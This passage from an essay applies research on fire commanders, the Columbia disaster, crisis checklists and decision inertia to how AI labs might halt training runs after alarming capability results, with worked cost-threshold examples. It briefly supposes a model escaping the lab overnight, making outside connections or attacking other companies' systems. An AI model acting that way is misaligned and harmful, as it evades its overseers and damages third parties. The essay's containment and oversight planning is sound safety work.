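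- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, so that what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens next.
- The person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Firefighting largely meets both conditions, as does the care of newborn babies, where experienced nurses can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and experts do no better at it than attentive newspaper readers. A fire in a skyscraper with hidden damage to the heat shielding around its supports would fail the second, because there would be valid signs of collapse but no one would have had a chance to learn them.

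Whether an AI lab leader's situation meets the first condition depends on the decision. A security engineer reading an alert about network traffic has fairly regular cues to go on. So, probably, does an evaluator who sees an implausibly high score and suspects a fault in the test. But there is little reason to think that anything visible in the first hours reliably indicates what a new ability will lead to outside the lab. For instance, the cipher weaknesses found in July and December came from much the same ability but called for opposite responses.

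The second condition is even harder to meet, because real jumps are rare and pauses bring little feedback. What feedback there is could also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A lab leader who releases a model after a scare and sees no harm for six months may conclude that scares are overblown, even if the harm is just rare or slow to appear. A leader who always pauses will also see no harm, and may feel just as sure that pausing was right.

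Lab leaders may therefore have good intuition for some parts of the problem and poor intuition for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. Skill in one part can make leaders overconfident in the rest. For example, ten years of correctly judging which research ideas will work teaches an executive very little about whether a model is safe to release.

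Leaders can't rely on how sure they feel to tell the two apart. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, even if it is thin. *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias in High-Pressure Fire-Incident Training Command* (Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence with knowledge in 19 British fire officers. The officers commanded two simulated incidents about a year apart, and a bad assessment could cost them part of their salary. After the first, a school fire, each officer judged 24 statements about the incident true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. Most knew a good deal about what had happened, but how much they knew did not correlate significantly with how much they thought they knew in either exercise. With only 19 officers, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

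Kahneman and Klein also discuss a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in only eight, with no difference in the rest. Formulas do better when cues are weak, largely because they are consistent. This gives labs some reason to prefer fixed rules to hunches, but building a good formula requires a set of similar past cases, which labs don't have.

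### What commanders do when the situation is new

If recognition fails, commanders could in principle slow down and think of something better. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, examined this with 43 British incident commanders, who had an average of 16 years' experience in command. UK fire services allow commanders to depart from standard procedure under certain conditions, for instance to save a life. Each commander dealt with two simulated incidents. One was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, which the standard procedure covered completely. In the other, five young children had fallen into a deep sinkhole in a remote place, and some might die if the commander waited for the specialist rescue team.

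Ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, where the rules allowed it, and 23 did so at the flat fire, where there was no need. The sinkhole was more stressful, which fits the idea that stress pushes people towards habit. However, the incidents also differed in many other ways, and caution could explain much of the result. To improvise at the sinkhole, a commander had to send a firefighter down with equipment that couldn't bring them back up, whereas at the flat fire it meant sending in one crew without a second to protect it.

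For a lab, the finding is mildly reassuring about the first halt. If people fall back on procedure when they face something unprecedented, they will probably follow a procedure for stopping the run. What follows is worrying, because no procedure can anticipate everything a new model might do, and somebody has to notice when the familiar response doesn't fit.

### Thirty-three incidents on camera

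Until recently, most of what psychologists knew about commanders' thinking came from interviews. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) instead put cameras on the helmets of British incident commanders and recorded them at 33 real incidents, from minor ones to major road accidents. National guidance told commanders to gather information, make a plan and then act. To find out whether they did, the researchers sorted everything on the recordings into three categories:

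- **Situation assessment:** taking in information, as in "There's smoke issuing."
- **Plan formulation:** identifying the problem, ordering tasks or giving reasons, as in "We need to stop fire spread."
- **Plan execution:** giving and controlling orders, such as telling a crew to search the first floor.

They then removed repeats, so that three observations in a row counted as one spell of assessment, and looked at what came next. The key measure is

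P(action | assessment) = moves from assessment to action ÷ all moves out of assessment.

After assessment, a commander can move only to planning or to action, so a 0.5 probability of moving to action means that the two are equally likely. At the real incidents, the probability was significantly above 0.5. Commanders usually went straight from assessment to action, even in the opening minutes, when one would expect the most planning.

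This is what Klein's model predicts, but the commanders may have planned silently, in which case the camera recordings show only that they didn't share their plans. That would still be a problem, because a crew that doesn't know the purpose of an order can't tell the commander when the order no longer serves that purpose.

### The decision-control experiments

The obvious remedy would be to make commanders compare options, as the textbooks recommend, but there is seldom time, and it would throw away the speed that experience gives them. Cohen-Hatton and Honey tried something smaller. They let recognition supply the action and added a quick check before the commander carried it out. The check consists of three questions, which they called decision controls:

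- Why am I doing this? (What is my goal?)
- What do I expect to happen?
- Is the benefit worth the risk?

Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, tested the questions in three experiments. In each, they randomly assigned commanders to one of two training sessions lasting about an hour. Both sessions had slides and then 11 short video clips of a rescue from a car in floodwater. After each clip, the standard group said what they would do next and why, while the other group said what they would do next with reference to the three questions. Neither group received feedback on their answers.

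The first experiment began with 48 commanders, who averaged about 12 years of command experience. Two got motion sickness in the virtual-reality headsets, which left 46. Within an hour of the training, each commander dealt with a house fire with a child inside, a road collision with a trapped casualty, and a fire in a skip behind a shop. Assistants in the next room played the other characters. Each scenario contained ten injects, which are new events or pieces of information that the organisers introduce during the exercise. Two of the ten were surprises, such as the water supply failing.

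The second experiment used the same scenarios on a training ground, with real crews and a fire engine. Because this was expensive, only ten commanders took part. In the third, the researchers set fire to a disused building, and 24 commanders responded to the house-fire scenario as they would to an emergency call.

| | Virtual reality | Training ground | Live burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders analysed | 46 | 10 | 24 |
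| Fewer moves straight from assessment to action (d) | 1.62 | 2.82 | 1.87 |
| Instances of anticipation: decision controls / standard | 11.79 / 4.95 | 4.80 / 3.20 | 4.92 / 0.92 |
| Seconds to respond to a surprise: decision controls / standard | 4.45 / 5.73 | 1.76 / 2.59 | 2.67 / 1.50 |

In all three settings, commanders with standard training tended to go straight from assessment to action, as commanders did at the real incidents. Those who had learned the three questions did this much less often. In virtual reality they were more likely to plan next than to act, and in the other two experiments there was no significant difference between the two. A d of 1.62 means that the average commander with the new training skipped planning less often than about 95 per cent of the standard group did. The effect on the training ground was even larger, but that estimate is very rough because each group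 had only five people.

"Anticipation" means a commander said something about how the incident would develop, such as that the fire would probably spread next door. The new training more than doubled anticipation in virtual reality and raised it fivefold at the live burn. The difference on the training ground could easily be due to chance.

The new training didn't detectably slow the commanders either. Those who received it were slightly faster in two experiments and over a second slower at the live burn (d = 0.72), but none of the differences in response time was statistically significant. With only 24 people in the study, the slowdown at the live burn could still be a real effect. An extra second might occasionally matter in a fire, but it wouldn't in a lab.

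### How far the results go

These are very large effects for an hour's training of people with a decade of experience. They may partly reflect an overlap between the training and the measure, because commanders practised stating their goals aloud and the researchers counted stated reasons as planning. Some commanders may have thought as before but said more of it aloud. Cohen-Hatton and Honey also coded the recordings themselves, and they report no step to keep themselves from knowing which training a commander had received. They agreed on more than 95 per cent of a sample, but they could have shared the same bias.

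Saying more of it may still be useful, since colleagues can only challenge a plan they have heard. But the experiments did not measure whether communication improved or whether the decisions were better (for example, whether more simulated casualties survived), and Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge both gaps.

The other main weakness is that the commanders used the questions within about an hour of learning them, so the experiments can't show whether they would have remembered them a month later. This matters because a lab might go many months between jumps.

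The training had the least effect on the third question, about risks and benefits. In the first two experiments, commanders with the new training mentioned goals and expected outcomes far more often than the others, but any increase in mentions of risks and benefits was not statistically significant. The increase was clear only at the live burn. This should perhaps worry a lab more than a fire service, because a lab's hardest choices are about whether a benefit justifies a risk.

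British emergency services have nonetheless adopted the method widely. According to Cardiff University, where the research took place, decision controls are part of the national guidance for fire commanders and, since 2016, of the joint doctrine that police, fire and ambulance services use in major incidents. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Decision-making*, guidance for control-room staff, extends the process to slower, more analytical decisions, which are closer to those a lab faces after the first hour. Adoption on this scale suggests that busy people find the questions usable, but it is not evidence that the questions lead to better outcomes.

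The main reason to try them in an AI lab is that they take only an hour of a leader's time, which is worth spending even if the true effect is a fraction of the measured one. They also don't depend on deep experience the way recognition does, since a person can ask what they expect to happen without having seen anything similar. It is less clear whether an inexperienced person would answer well. All the participants were experienced commanders who knew how fires behave, so their answers to the second question were probably useful.

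### Other ways to train judgement

Three other methods aim at the same weakness, and all have thinner evidence behind them.

ShadowBox, which grew out of Klein's work, tries to teach experts' judgement without an expert present. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The natural measure of success is how closely trainees come to agree with the panel. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, trace this research from field studies in the 1980s to practical tools like ShadowBox. Wright worked for the company that sells it.

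Agreement with experts is a sensible goal where experts are reliably right, but there can hardly be any experts on capability jumps yet, judging by Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. A lab could still use the format for narrower skills, such as telling a real escape from a false alarm, with its best security engineers as the panel. For the larger decisions, a panel whose members disagree might be more useful, because trainees would learn which considerations they had overlooked instead of copying an answer.

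The US Navy started its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, in response to the USS Vincennes disaster. One strand, led by the psychologist Marvin Cohen, trained officers to question a first impression when time allowed. The officer builds a story that would have to be true if the impression were right, looks for evidence that doesn't fit, and asks what assumptions are needed to explain it away. In one exercise, the instructor announces that an infallible crystal ball has shown the officer's assessment to be wrong, and the officer must find another explanation for the same evidence.

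In tests with naval officers, those with this training noticed more conflicting evidence and came up with more alternative explanations. As with decision controls, the tests mainly measured how people think, not how events turn out. The method is slower than decision controls but suits ambiguous evidence better, because people use it to check the assessment itself, whereas with decision controls they mostly take the assessment for granted and check the action. In a lab, it would fit the days after a halt, when the team has to work out whether a startling score reflects a real ability, a leaked answer key or a grading error.

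In a premortem, a team describes its plan and then imagines that it has ended in disaster. Each member spends two minutes writing down why the plan failed, and the facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend the exercise because people think of more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain, and because it makes it acceptable to voice doubts that a committed team would otherwise suppress.

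Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a test of whether premortems improve decisions. There is some evidence that the exercise lowers people's confidence in a plan. That helps if they were overconfident, but it might also make a team that is already reluctant to act more hesitant. A lab would probably gain most from doing a premortem of its emergency plan on a quiet day. During a jump, a premortem is better suited to choices the lab can't reverse, such as a release, than to the first halt.

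Teams may need such methods more than individuals do. In *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, Wilkinson (2020) analysed video of the senior multi-agency groups that run Britain's response to major emergencies, and found that they rarely considered alternative courses of action in exercises.

### The three questions applied to a lab decision

Suppose that at six in the evening, a test suggests that a model still in training can break into well-defended computer systems. The head of research immediately thinks of halting the training run. Nobody has tested decision controls on a choice like this, so this example only illustrates how they might work.

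**What is my goal?** She wants to prevent anyone, including the model itself, from using this ability before the lab understands it. Halting the run will keep the model from getting stronger, but forty researchers can still use yesterday's saved copy, with tools and an internet connection. So she decides to also cut off access to that copy for everyone except the test team.

**What do I expect to happen?** Within ten minutes, the access logs should show only the test team's accounts. By noon tomorrow, the team should have repeated the test on newly written tasks. If other accounts are still active at a quarter past six, something is wrong and she has reason to look for the problem right away, as the officer in the burning house did when the water had too little effect.

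**Is the benefit worth the risk?** Forty people lose most of a day's work, and a launch may slip. She can restore access in the morning, but if someone misuses the model or it gets out overnight, she can't undo that. On these facts the restriction is clearly worth it, though the decision would be much harder if it had to last a month.

She can order the halt before going through the questions, which might take two minutes. The questions are more useful for the second order than the first. They also work better when she answers them aloud. If she says "I expect only the test team to have access by ten past six", a colleague who knows that an outside testing company also has a copy of the model can correct her before she relies on that expectation.

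## Why leaders delay when evidence is ambiguous and every option is bad

Fire commanders tend to act before they have said much about a plan. The senior officials who run the response to a whole disaster often have the opposite problem and discuss the options until it is too late to use them. After the first hour of a capability jump, a lab's leaders are probably more like the officials, because they come from different departments, none of them has seen the situation before, and every option has a downside.

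*Decision inertia in critical incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) defines decision inertia as continued deliberation that brings no useful new information and lets the chance to act pass. Observers can easily confuse it with other kinds of inaction.

- Someone who avoids a choice stops thinking about it or hands it to a colleague. Someone in a state of inertia wants to decide and keeps working on the problem.
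- Someone who waits sensibly expects a particular piece of information and knows how it could change the decision.
- Someone with omission bias prefers harm that comes from doing nothing, because they feel less responsible for it. Someone in a state of inertia fears the results of acting and of not acting.

Some psychologists also use "decision inertia" to mean repeating a past choice whatever the new evidence shows. That is a separate problem, but the two can be hard to tell apart in real cases. The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) gives the Grenfell Tower fire in London as an example of inertia. Those in charge took too long to realise that the fire was out of control and to tell residents to get out, and 72 people died. But commanders who haven't noticed that a plan has failed are not yet agonising over its replacement, so Grenfell seems at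 least as much a case of repeating a past choice.

### How deliberation becomes a loop

Power and Alison describe a loop in which the decision maker assesses the situation, thinks of options and evaluates them. If every option has a serious drawback, none passes, so the decision maker goes back to the situation to look for a fact that would make one of them acceptable. This is reasonable the first time, but it becomes inertia when no such fact exists or can be found in time.

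*Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (Power and Alison, 2017) reports interviews with 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders who had served for an average of 24 years. Each described a difficult decision that would have been very hard to reverse. The incidents included riots, hostage-takings, gas leaks and floods. The commanders wanted to save lives and to avoid making things worse, and these goals conflicted. They imagined what could go wrong if they sent people in, then what could go wrong if they didn't, and delayed while they looked for the least bad moment.

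Some of their fears were about the incident itself, such as injuries to their own crews. Others were about the personal consequences, including embarrassment, criticism from colleagues and years of legal scrutiny over one decision. One police commander admitted that such worries cause delays, although they are "not really about public safety as such". Lab leaders probably have similar worries about whether to pause a training run. Pausing over what turns out to be a grading error is embarrassing, and failing to pause before a real incident could end a career.

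Doubts about colleagues also slowed the commanders down. Outright distrust caused little delay, because a commander could give the task to someone else. Commanders lost more time when they didn't know whether to trust someone, or when they disagreed with advice from someone they trusted a great deal. Such disagreements may be common in labs whose leaders have worked together for years.

The interviews show what inertia is like for experienced people, but not how common it is. The commanders volunteered, they were describing events from memory, and Power and Alison deliberately did not count how many of them raised each point. Commanders also said they could overcome inertia because they had experience and felt that deciding was their job. Lab leaders can also feel that deciding is their job, but they can hardly have comparable experience.

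### A simulated disaster with 14 agencies

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, studied a two-day exercise in which 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military, responded to a simulated plane crash over a major city. The researchers tracked how often participants communicated, with whom and about what. Five experts then went back over the turning points at leisure. Three barriers stood out:

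- The problem had no time limit.
- It involved several agencies.
- Nobody had identified an overall goal that the agencies shared.

Under these conditions, agencies communicated less with each other. They looked internally for more information, much of it redundant, when they should have been discussing decisions and carrying them out.

The first barrier is the lack of a deadline. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, explains that people without a deadline feel less need to commit, and the situation may get worse while they wait. Severe time pressure is also harmful, because it leaves no time to compare options or check the facts. Nobody has established how much pressure is best for emergency commanders.

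Alison and colleagues studied a single exercise and did not set the three conditions, so the problems without a time limit may also have been harder in other ways. But all three conditions could easily arise in a lab that has just halted a training run. The halt removes the deadline, because nothing visibly gets worse while the run is off. Research, security, legal and policy staff each have part of the evidence. They may also lack a common goal, if some are asking whether the model is safe and others when they can release it. If the findings carry over, inertia would be a greater danger to a lab in the second week of a crisis than in the first hour.

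### Groups that explore and groups that commit

*Variation in exploration and exploitation in group decision-making* (Wilkinson, Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2021) analysed video of 18 groups at training events in Wales. Each group had about eight senior members from the emergency services, health boards, government and similar bodies. Nine groups dealt with a chemical fire at an industrial site, and nine with a crash between a passenger train and a truck carrying a hazardous substance. Both scenarios involved a plume of smoke, and each group had to decide whether to evacuate people nearby. Each meeting lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

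The researchers sorted the discussion into assessment, planning and action, as they had for fire commanders. Unlike the commanders, the groups usually went from assessment to planning. From planning, they were as likely to return to assessment as to move on to action. Some groups often went back and forth between assessment and planning, which Wilkinson and colleagues call exploration. Others moved to and from action more often. The paper calls this exploitation, and it amounts to committing to a course based on the information available.

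Thirteen of the 18 groups reached a decision in the meeting, and ten of those chose to evacuate. Among the 13, groups that explored more took more steps to decide (r = 0.55). The researchers also compared the six groups that leaned towards exploring with the seven that leaned towards committing. The difference in steps was large (d = 1.61), but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few groups.

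A step here is a switch from one activity to another, so more steps need not mean more minutes. The link could also be partly built into the measure, because each switch between assessment and planning counts as a step. But groups that scored high on committing also switched a lot over the whole meeting, and they did not take more steps to reach the decision, so the measure is unlikely to explain the whole link.

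The slower groups were not necessarily wrong, because the organisers designed both scenarios to have no correct answer. In the train crash, for instance, nobody knew how toxic the smoke was, and there weren't enough resources to evacuate everyone. A group that took 25 steps could have been dithering or thinking carefully, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that inertia and exploration are hard to tell apart. The five groups that made no decision are more worrying, although the groups at the chemical fire weren't explicitly told to decide whether to evacuate.

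### The foam strike on Columbia

Leaders can also lose time by asking too few questions. The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. NASA staff noticed the strike the next day while reviewing film of the launch.

The foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia was an ambiguous warning. Foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 shuttle missions with available images (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003), and NASA had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. But nobody had ever seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent (NASA, 2013). None of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear image of the damage.

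While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, three people asked for military images of its wing. The accident investigation board also counted eight missed opportunities to find out more about possible damage. On the seventh day of the flight, a manager phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, the chair of the mission management team, had the effort stopped. Meanwhile, engineers used a mathematical model that predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted the prediction because the model tended to overestimate.

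On the ninth day, an engineering manager told Ham's team that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but no sign of danger to the flight. Ham concluded that there was "nothing that we're going to do different". The official minutes did not mention the strike. Most of her questions about the foam were about what it meant for the next launch. The engineers still wanted images, but managers required them to show that images were mandatory, which was hard to do without knowing how bad the damage was. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

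Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006), in *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, call the time between an ambiguous warning and the disaster a recovery window, when people can still act to prevent the harm. They argue that organisations tend to waste it by playing down a threat that is not yet certain.

NASA's managers settled the question early in the Columbia case and turned down information that might have helped. This isn't decision inertia in the strict sense, in which a group keeps collecting information that can't help it. The managers thought images of the wing would be pointless, partly because they assumed nobody could save the crew even if the damage was severe. After the accident, the board described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

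### The hindsight objection

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The investigators knew that the wing had failed. The exchanges they list as eight missed opportunities may have seemed routine at the time, and no comparable report covers the warnings that NASA managers were right to dismiss. The images might not have helped, either. According to CBS News, Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, told senators it was unclear whether even the most sophisticated spy satellites would have detected the damage.

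For these reasons, it would be unfair to say that the managers should have known the wing was broken. It is fairer to say that they should have asked for images, because engineers were asking for them at the time, without knowing the outcome. The Defense Department was willing to help, though getting the images would probably have disrupted the mission somewhat. Gehman himself criticized the process. Nobody knows whether images would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported from the same testimony.

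### When waiting is worthwhile

Inertia and the Columbia case both suggest that delay is justified only if information expected before the deadline could change the decision.

Suppose a leader is choosing between two options and expects a report tonight. If she would make the same choice whatever the report contains, she can make it now and lose nothing. If some plausible finding would change her mind, the report is worth something, and she has to compare that with the cost of waiting. An expected-loss calculation can put rough numbers on the comparison, but a team can get a long way with three questions:

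1. When do we lose the option we might want?
2. What will we know by then that we don't know now?
3. Which result would make us choose differently?

If nobody can answer the third question, the team is probably repeating the same deliberation. It may understandably still want more evidence to defend the decision later, but it can collect that after acting.

The test can go wrong if the team has thought of too few options. NASA's managers could have applied it honestly and concluded that images would change nothing, because they saw no way to deal with a damaged wing. So before a team decides that no information could matter, it should ask someone else to look for options it has missed.

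Leaders who halt a run before waiting for the results of checks usually have longer to decide, so more checks are worth waiting for. Some still aren't, because the losses from the halt grow each day.

### A surprising result that may be an error

Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Wednesday, a model scores far above the forecast on a hacking test. The lab plans to give all its staff access to the model at 9 a.m. the next day. The score could reflect a real ability, a leak of the answers into the training data, or a grading error. The times in the table are invented, but the reasoning would be similar with different ones.

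| Check | Result due | Could it change Thursday's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same test again | Wednesday, 5 pm | Hardly. It could rule out a fluke, but a leak or a grading fault would probably give the same high score |
| Read a sample of the model's attempts | Wednesday, 8 pm | Yes. Copied answers or failures marked as successes might show up |
| Write new tasks and test the model on them | Friday evening | Only if the lab postpones the launch |
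| Ask outside experts what the ability would mean for the world | In three weeks | No, though it might affect a public release |

The lab should therefore wait until eight for the second check. If that check finds no error, the lab should postpone the launch until it has the results from the new tasks. A two-day delay would do little harm, and those results are the best evidence the lab can get on whether the ability is real. Keeping the model from staff for three weeks to hear from the outside experts would be much harder to justify, unless their answer could change who should have access.

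If staff were already using the model, the lab should restrict access before doing any of this, because the harm could happen while it waits. If the team finds a grading fault, it has learned only that the score is wrong. The model might still have the ability, so the new tasks would still be worth running.

The same reasoning applies to the 25 days OpenAI took to confirm its finding about Astra. With extra monitoring already in place, further testing was worthwhile if the results could still change who would get the model and with what protections, which seems likely. But an outsider can't tell how much of that time was useful without knowing what each test could have changed.

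### Remedies for inertia

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few. *Virtue, choice, and storytelling* (May, Palace and colleagues, 2025) tested one in an experiment with 119 people, whose average age was 23. Only six had experience of emergency decisions. Participants explored a virtual scene in which a suicide bomber was holding four hostages and an injured woman lay on the floor. Beforehand, the researchers told everyone that their job was to save as many people as possible. They also told a randomly chosen group that it isn't always possible to save everyone and that it was okay to save only a few. The group given this "grim" version had lower scores for decision inertia (a standardised regression coefficient of −0.29).

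The idea is encouraging, but the score is hard to trust. It comes mainly from a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards, and May and colleagues chose the weight of each part. As published, the formula adds points for relying on one's training, which should, if anything, lower a score for inertia. It also adds more points for choosing to save the hostages than for refusing to choose. The result therefore doesn't establish that the grim version made anyone decide sooner or better.

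The other remedies are still proposals, at least as treatments for inertia:

- CREST recommends teaching decision makers to accept the least bad option, starting from the goal instead of the choice, setting deadlines, and practising often with feedback. It draws on debriefs of real incidents and observations of exercises.
- Wilkinson and colleagues suggest training the chair to notice when a group keeps asking for more information, or bringing in a "critical friend" to point it out. They also suggest mixing people who like to explore with people who like to commit. A simple betting game could identify them: on each turn, a player either watches the outcome and learns from it, or bets without seeing the result until the end.
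- Power and Alison suggest training commanders in decision skills as well as technical ones, using realistic problems that build confidence.

The questions that make up the decision controls also begin with the goal, and experimental evidence shows that they change how commanders think. But the commanders in those experiments tended to act too soon, so it is unclear whether the questions would help people who are stalling.

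A lab should probably try deadlines first, because they take almost no effort to set and they address a barrier that researchers have seen in a realistic exercise. The main danger is that a deadline is too short for the team to complete its most useful check, so whoever sets it should first ask when that result is due.

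## Triggers, checklists and stop authority agreed in advance

A lab can set a deadline months before it needs one, and it can also decide in advance most of what it will do in the first hour of a crisis. Stress harms working memory most when people have a lot to keep in mind, so each question the lab answers beforehand leaves them less to work out under stress. A group is also less likely to keep debating a choice it has already made.

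An arrangement of this kind has five parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example for a model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which observable result sets off the response | The model breaks into one of the hardest test networks without help |
| Default action | What happens unless a named person decides otherwise | The run halts and only the test team keeps access |
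| Named decider | Who may change the default | The safety lead on duty, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | When the decider has to confirm or change it | Noon the next day |
| Condition for resuming | What evidence ends the response | Two independent checks find no such ability, or safeguards against it are working |

The default action is probably the most useful of the five. If a lab has no default and its leaders can't agree, the run continues. If the default is to halt, the run stays off while they argue, and anyone who wants to restart it has to justify doing so. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, the teams on call have to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false.

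A trigger has to be something people can observe, such as a test score or a connection to an outside address. If the trigger were "the model becomes dangerous," people would be much more likely to argue about whether it had been met.

### Crisis checklists in simulated operations

The best evidence that written instructions help in an emergency comes from surgery. In a trial published in 2013, Alexander Arriaga of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues had 17 operating teams manage 106 simulated crises. HealthDay reported that the teams used crisis checklists in a randomly chosen half of the scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. They missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with the checklists, compared with 23 per cent from memory.

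The risk of missing a step was 0.28 times as high with a checklist (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42), after adjustment for the hospital, the scenario, practice and fatigue. Every team did better with the checklists than without. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the team to use a checklist if they were the patient.

This is a large effect from a randomised trial, but the trial measured whether steps were completed, not whether patients survived. It also depended on doctors already knowing which steps save lives in each crisis. A lab knows the right steps for only part of its problem. It can write a checklist for halting a run, cutting off access, securing the weights and preserving the logs, because those steps are much the same whatever the model has done, but it can't write one for establishing what a new ability means.

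### Routine checklists in Ontario

Surgical teams also use a checklist in routine operations, for instance to confirm that they have the right patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that in an early study by Haynes and colleagues (2009), deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

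Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt such checklists, which allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. Complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and deaths did not fall significantly.

One explanation is that the early study was too optimistic. It had no randomised control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have produced some of the benefit. Ontario's study had the same weakness, but it covered nearly the whole province, so enthusiastic hospitals could not dominate the results. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. According to The Hospitalist, Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial that the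 hospitals' own reports of full compliance were unlikely to be accurate.

A lab's emergency list is more like Arriaga's crisis checklists than Ontario's routine ones, because people would open it only when something had gone wrong. Ontario's experience is still a warning about what happens when management announces a checklist and then counts it as done. With little effort, the lab could test whether its list is ready to use by asking the engineer on call, without notice, to find it and carry out the first three steps on a test system.

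### If-then plans

A trigger paired with a default action resembles what psychologists call an implementation intention, or if-then plan, of the form "If Y happens, I will do X." These plans tie an action to a cue because even very motivated people sometimes fail to act on their goals, as Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer note in *Goal Implementation*.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* pooled 94 tests and found that people who planned in advance when and how they would act were more likely to achieve their goals (d = 0.65). A later meta-analysis of 642 tests put the effect between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 61 to 75 per cent of people without one. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal.

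An instruction such as "If the monitor reports an outside connection, I halt the run and then phone the safety lead" is therefore better for an engineer on call than "Respond promptly to containment alerts". Saying it aloud a few times would probably help. But much of this research concerns people pursuing their own goals, such as exercising more. In a lab, one person may write the plan, another may see the cue and a third may be set back by the halt. The plan may have little effect if the person who has to act doesn't want to pause.

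### How probable the danger has to be

People tend to assume that a lab should halt only when danger is likely. A simple calculation suggests that the bar should often be far lower. Let

- p be the probability that the danger is real,
- L the loss if it is real and the lab carries on,
- r the share of that loss that a pause would avoid,
- C the cost of the pause.

A pause saves p × r × L on average and costs C, so it is worthwhile when

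p > C/(rL).

Suppose a pause costs $20 million and would avoid half of a $5 billion loss. The threshold probability of the loss, above which a pause is worth its cost, is $20 million/(0.5 × $5 billion), or 0.8 per cent. These values are illustrative, but the threshold will be low whenever the loss is hundreds of times the cost of the pause and a pause would avoid a large share of it.

Suppose that 1 per cent of new models have the dangerous ability, and that the lab's test flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless and it flags 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, so the probability of danger after an alarm is 13.9 per cent, which is still 17 times the threshold. Pausing after an alarm would save about $348 million on average and cost $20 million, even though most alarms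 are false.

The starting probability of 1 per cent is slightly above the threshold, so on these numbers the lab should hold back until it has run the test. If the test finds nothing, the probability drops to 0.2 per cent and the lab can carry on.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss if the danger is real | Pause above this probability | After an alarm (13.9%) | After a clear test (0.2%) |
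|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 20% | Carry on | Carry on |
| $1 billion | 4% | Pause | Carry on |
| $5 billion | 0.8% | Pause | Carry on |
| $50 billion | 0.08% | Pause | Pause |

For comparison, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. If the potential loss is $1 billion, a lab should pause when this test raises an alarm. In the last row, it should pause even when the test raises no alarm, which means the test is too weak for stakes that high. The sensible response would be to build a better test, because an indefinite pause would cost far more than $20 million.

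People will probably argue most about r. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause might avoid only 1 per cent of the loss. The threshold for a $5 billion loss then rises to 40 per cent, and an alarm no longer justifies a pause. After an alarm, a pause breaks even if r is about 3 per cent. For a danger inside the lab, such as a model that is attacking other companies' systems, r is well above that, because halting the run would stop most of the harm. It is less clear that r reaches 3 per cent when the worry is that the ability will spread through the whole industry.

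Nobody will know these values precisely during a crisis, but the team only has to agree on whether the probability of danger, p, is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 per cent, the first halt is warranted whether p is 5 or 30 per cent, and the team can debate the exact figure later.

### False alarms and staged responses

A lab that ran this test 200 times a year would get 11 or 12 alarms, about ten of them false. On paper, the one or two real alarms easily justify the false ones, but someone who has been woken for ten false alarms may well respond more slowly to the next, and researchers who keep losing work will press for a less sensitive test.

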